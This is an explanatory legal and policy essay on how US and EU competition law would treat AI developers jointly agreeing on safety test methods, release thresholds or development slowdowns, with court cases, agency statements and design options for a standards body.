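In early 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, worked for companies or consultancies. This figure does not measure influence. A consultant may have no large technology company as a client, and national standards bodies cast the votes that adopt a standard. But the people who attend every meeting and write the drafts can shape a text long before the vote, as drug companies did at ICH.

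### When does American law allow a joint standard?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company that decides on its own to test more carefully or to delay a release, because there is no agreement.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes two ways that courts usually judge an agreement between companies. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, which means that no justification can make them lawful. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

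Standards normally fall under the rule of reason because they can increase competition. A common test lets customers compare models, and a newcomer that passes can win customers who had never heard of the company. This benefit disappears if some members use the standard-setting process to keep a rival's product off the market.

The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private fire-safety association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code allowed builders to run wiring through steel pipes, and a manufacturer proposed allowing plastic ones too. Steel companies claimed that plastic was dangerous in a fire. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390.

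The steel companies had not broken the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest of them, argued that because governments were so likely to adopt the code, it had been trying to influence legislation, which American competition law protects. The Court rejected this defence. The association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result, and a jury had found that the companies' conduct restrained trade.

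AI developers can therefore lawfully ask Congress or the Commerce Department to endorse their agenda. But they can't assume that the prospect of endorsement shields them from competition law for how they treat one another while writing it. Following the standards body's own rules isn't enough either if those rules let a few companies control the vote.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives some protection to the standards body itself. Courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it pays only actual damages when it loses a lawsuit, not the usual three times that amount.

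The Act protects only bodies that are about as open and balanced as a voluntary consensus body, so a group of three developers would struggle to qualify. It also protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages even if their authority qualified.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the 2004 Act amended, could help the companies directly. It offers similar benefits for joint research, including experiments and prototype testing. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could fit its definition, but that definition excludes agreements that restrict output.

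### What does European law require?

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on how it functions prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. In 2023 the European Commission issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They say that an agreement on standards will normally stay outside the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

- All competitors in the affected market can take part in writing the standard.
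- The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
- Nobody has to follow it.
- Anyone who wants to use it can get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

If an agreement fails to meet one of these conditions, the Commission examines its actual effects. Even a restrictive agreement can be lawful under Article 101(3) if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies have to judge this for themselves, and if they are wrong, they risk fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

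The condition on consumers could be hard for AI safety agreements to meet, because many of the people a safety rule protects are not customers. The guidelines let companies count wider benefits to society in sustainability agreements, but only where the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who bear the cost. This argument might work for biological weapons, because a developer's customers would be among the victims of a pandemic. It is weaker when a biased system harms people who never use AI. It is also unclear whether the Commission would treat AI safety as a form of sustainability.

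A case about diesel cars shows how technical cooperation can break competition law. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The three companies had discussed technology for cleaning exhaust gases, and then agreed not to compete by cleaning them better than the law required. Their cars met the legal standard, but the agreement gave the companies less reason to exceed it.

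### Three agreements compared

AI developers could agree on a test method, a threshold for release or a slower pace of development. The table shows roughly how competition law would treat each, though the details of an actual agreement could change the answer.

| | Shared test method | Shared release threshold | Agreement to slow development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies agree | How to test a model and report the results | Which results should stop a release | How fast they may improve their models |
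| What each still decides alone | Whether and when to release | Whether to release models below the threshold, and when | Much less about the timing and quality of its products |
| United States | Probably the rule of reason | Probably the rule of reason if the threshold is only advice; more doubtful if it binds | A serious risk of illegality *per se* |
| European Union | Normally allowed if the four conditions are met | Harder to defend if companies must follow it | Probably a restriction that needs to satisfy Article 101(3) |

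A shared test method is the safest of the three because each company remains free to ignore the result. The main danger is that the companies will share other information. If they test unreleased models together, they may learn about each other's capabilities and launch dates. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only already public models, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason. In 2026 the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models, but according to Fladgate the proposed terms again covered only commercial models. An independent laboratory could test unreleased models without passing the results to competitors.

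A test for biological weapons risk has to keep its questions secret, which makes the European condition on access harder to satisfy. The body could publish the method and let any developer submit a model for the same price and on the same terms. Outsiders would then have access to the test without seeing the questions.

A release threshold carries more risk because it affects which products people can buy. It can harm competition if it is so strict that only the developers who wrote it can pass. It can also do so if it is too lax and developers agree to do no more than it requires, as in the diesel case. The agreement should therefore state that members may set stricter limits and advertise them.

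*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that goes further than a threshold. If a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. A formal promise to pause carries far more, because competitors have agreed to supply less. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

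### Why slowing down is the hardest case

An agreement to slow development looks very much like the output restrictions that courts condemn without hearing a defence. Cement makers in a cartel produce less so that they can earn more from each bag. AI developers that agreed to improve their models more slowly may sincerely want to prevent a disaster, but they could also spend less on chips and researchers and would worry less about being overtaken.

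Companies in a cartel face a prisoner's dilemma too. Each would earn more by secretly undercutting the others, which is why cartels tend to collapse. Competition law is designed to make this dilemma hard to escape, because customers benefit when cartels fail. AI developers who want to stop racing need the same tools as a cartel, such as a clear promise, a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists.

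Checking compliance would be especially awkward. A missile is visible from a satellite, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The developers would need detailed information about each other's training, which competition lawyers tell rivals not to exchange. Outside evaluators could review this information instead and report only whether each developer had kept its promise.

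Even if a court agreed to hear the companies' reasons, it might not accept safety as one. In 1978 an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The developers could reply that the harm from AI might be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had not bought anything from them. Felstead thinks this argument may have merit, but a company's lawyers also have to consider that customers and state attorneys general can sue for triple damages even if federal officials approve of the pause.

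### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei's September essay proposed embedding outside evaluators in every frontier laboratory, coordinating among laboratories in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" for the laboratories to coordinate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

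They may both be right, because they seem to mean different activities. Companies can probably discuss test methods and security flaws under existing law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the same reasoning should apply to information about ways to bypass a model's safeguards. But that statement does not protect an agreement on how fast to develop models, which Amodei also wanted.

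Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. The combination worries him because regulation could keep new competitors out and an exemption could let existing companies cooperate.

Officials from the previous administration also doubted the need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust work under President Biden, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Companies have less reason to fear a federal case over sharing safety information when enforcers from both parties agree that they may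 share it. Private plaintiffs could still sue, though courts may find official guidance persuasive.

Amodei doesn't claim that cooperation among companies would be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's later statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei also repeated Anthropic's position that complying with regulation should bring no immunity. These statements weaken the charge that he simply wants protection, but they don't answer Ferguson's point about newcomers.

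It is less clear what the companies have requested. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. They may have done so after Woodward spoke. "Broad" is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's "narrow", unless different companies asked for different things.

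The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and began a joint public inquiry into new ones in February 2026. Comments closed in May, and AI Central reported in July that no replacement had appeared. In September Woodward said the administration was considering an update to the separate cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and it was still only considering this in October. The FTC's investigation of what AI companies disclose and how they contain their agents is separate from the joint inquiry.

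A company that doesn't want to wait can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. This process would suit a shared test method well. For an agreement to slow down, Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying would not be a conspiracy, and the rule would also bind companies such as Meta that oppose coordination. But he says Congress is unlikely to act soon.

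An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where Article 101 would still apply to an agreement that affected European customers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that she would invite frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. The invitation suggests political sympathy, but it would not exempt the companies from Article 101, and the Commission would have to reconcile it with its own duty to enforce competition law.

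### What would a fairer body cost?

The easiest improvement is for the body to publish drafts and answer comments on them. A small developer could then object before a rule made its product unlawful or unsaleable, and a regulator could see whether the body had taken the objection into account. This would add weeks or months to each standard, which matters when tests go out of date quickly. The body could reduce the delay by letting urgent changes take effect at once and expire unless members confirm them after consultation.

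Open membership would meet one of the European conditions and bring the body closer to the WTO's principles for international standards. But in *Allied Tube*, the steel companies won the vote by packing the meeting with their supporters, so the body would need to limit how many votes one company or one kind of interest could hold. It would also have to decide whether to admit Chinese developers. Excluding them would weaken its claim to be international, while admitting them could make American agencies less willing to share security information.

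Outsiders need votes as well as seats, or the companies can hear them out and then ignore them. If independent members held a majority, the founders would find it much harder to set a threshold to suit their own products. However, a company that loses an important vote can leave a voluntary body. Outsiders also need time and money to take part, which consumer groups in the transatlantic dialogues never had enough of. The body could pay outside members a fixed salary that the companies can't cut after an unwelcome decision.

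Public funding would make the body less dependent on the companies it judges. But taxpayers would pay for tests that some of the world's richest companies can easily afford, and a hostile administration could cut the budget or attach political conditions. A compulsory levy proportional to developers' revenue would avoid the first problem and reduce the second. At 0.02 per cent, the developer with $50 billion in revenue would still pay $10 million, but the one with $50 million would pay only $10,000. The larger companies would cover most of the cost of testing their smaller rivals, and only a legislature could make them do so.
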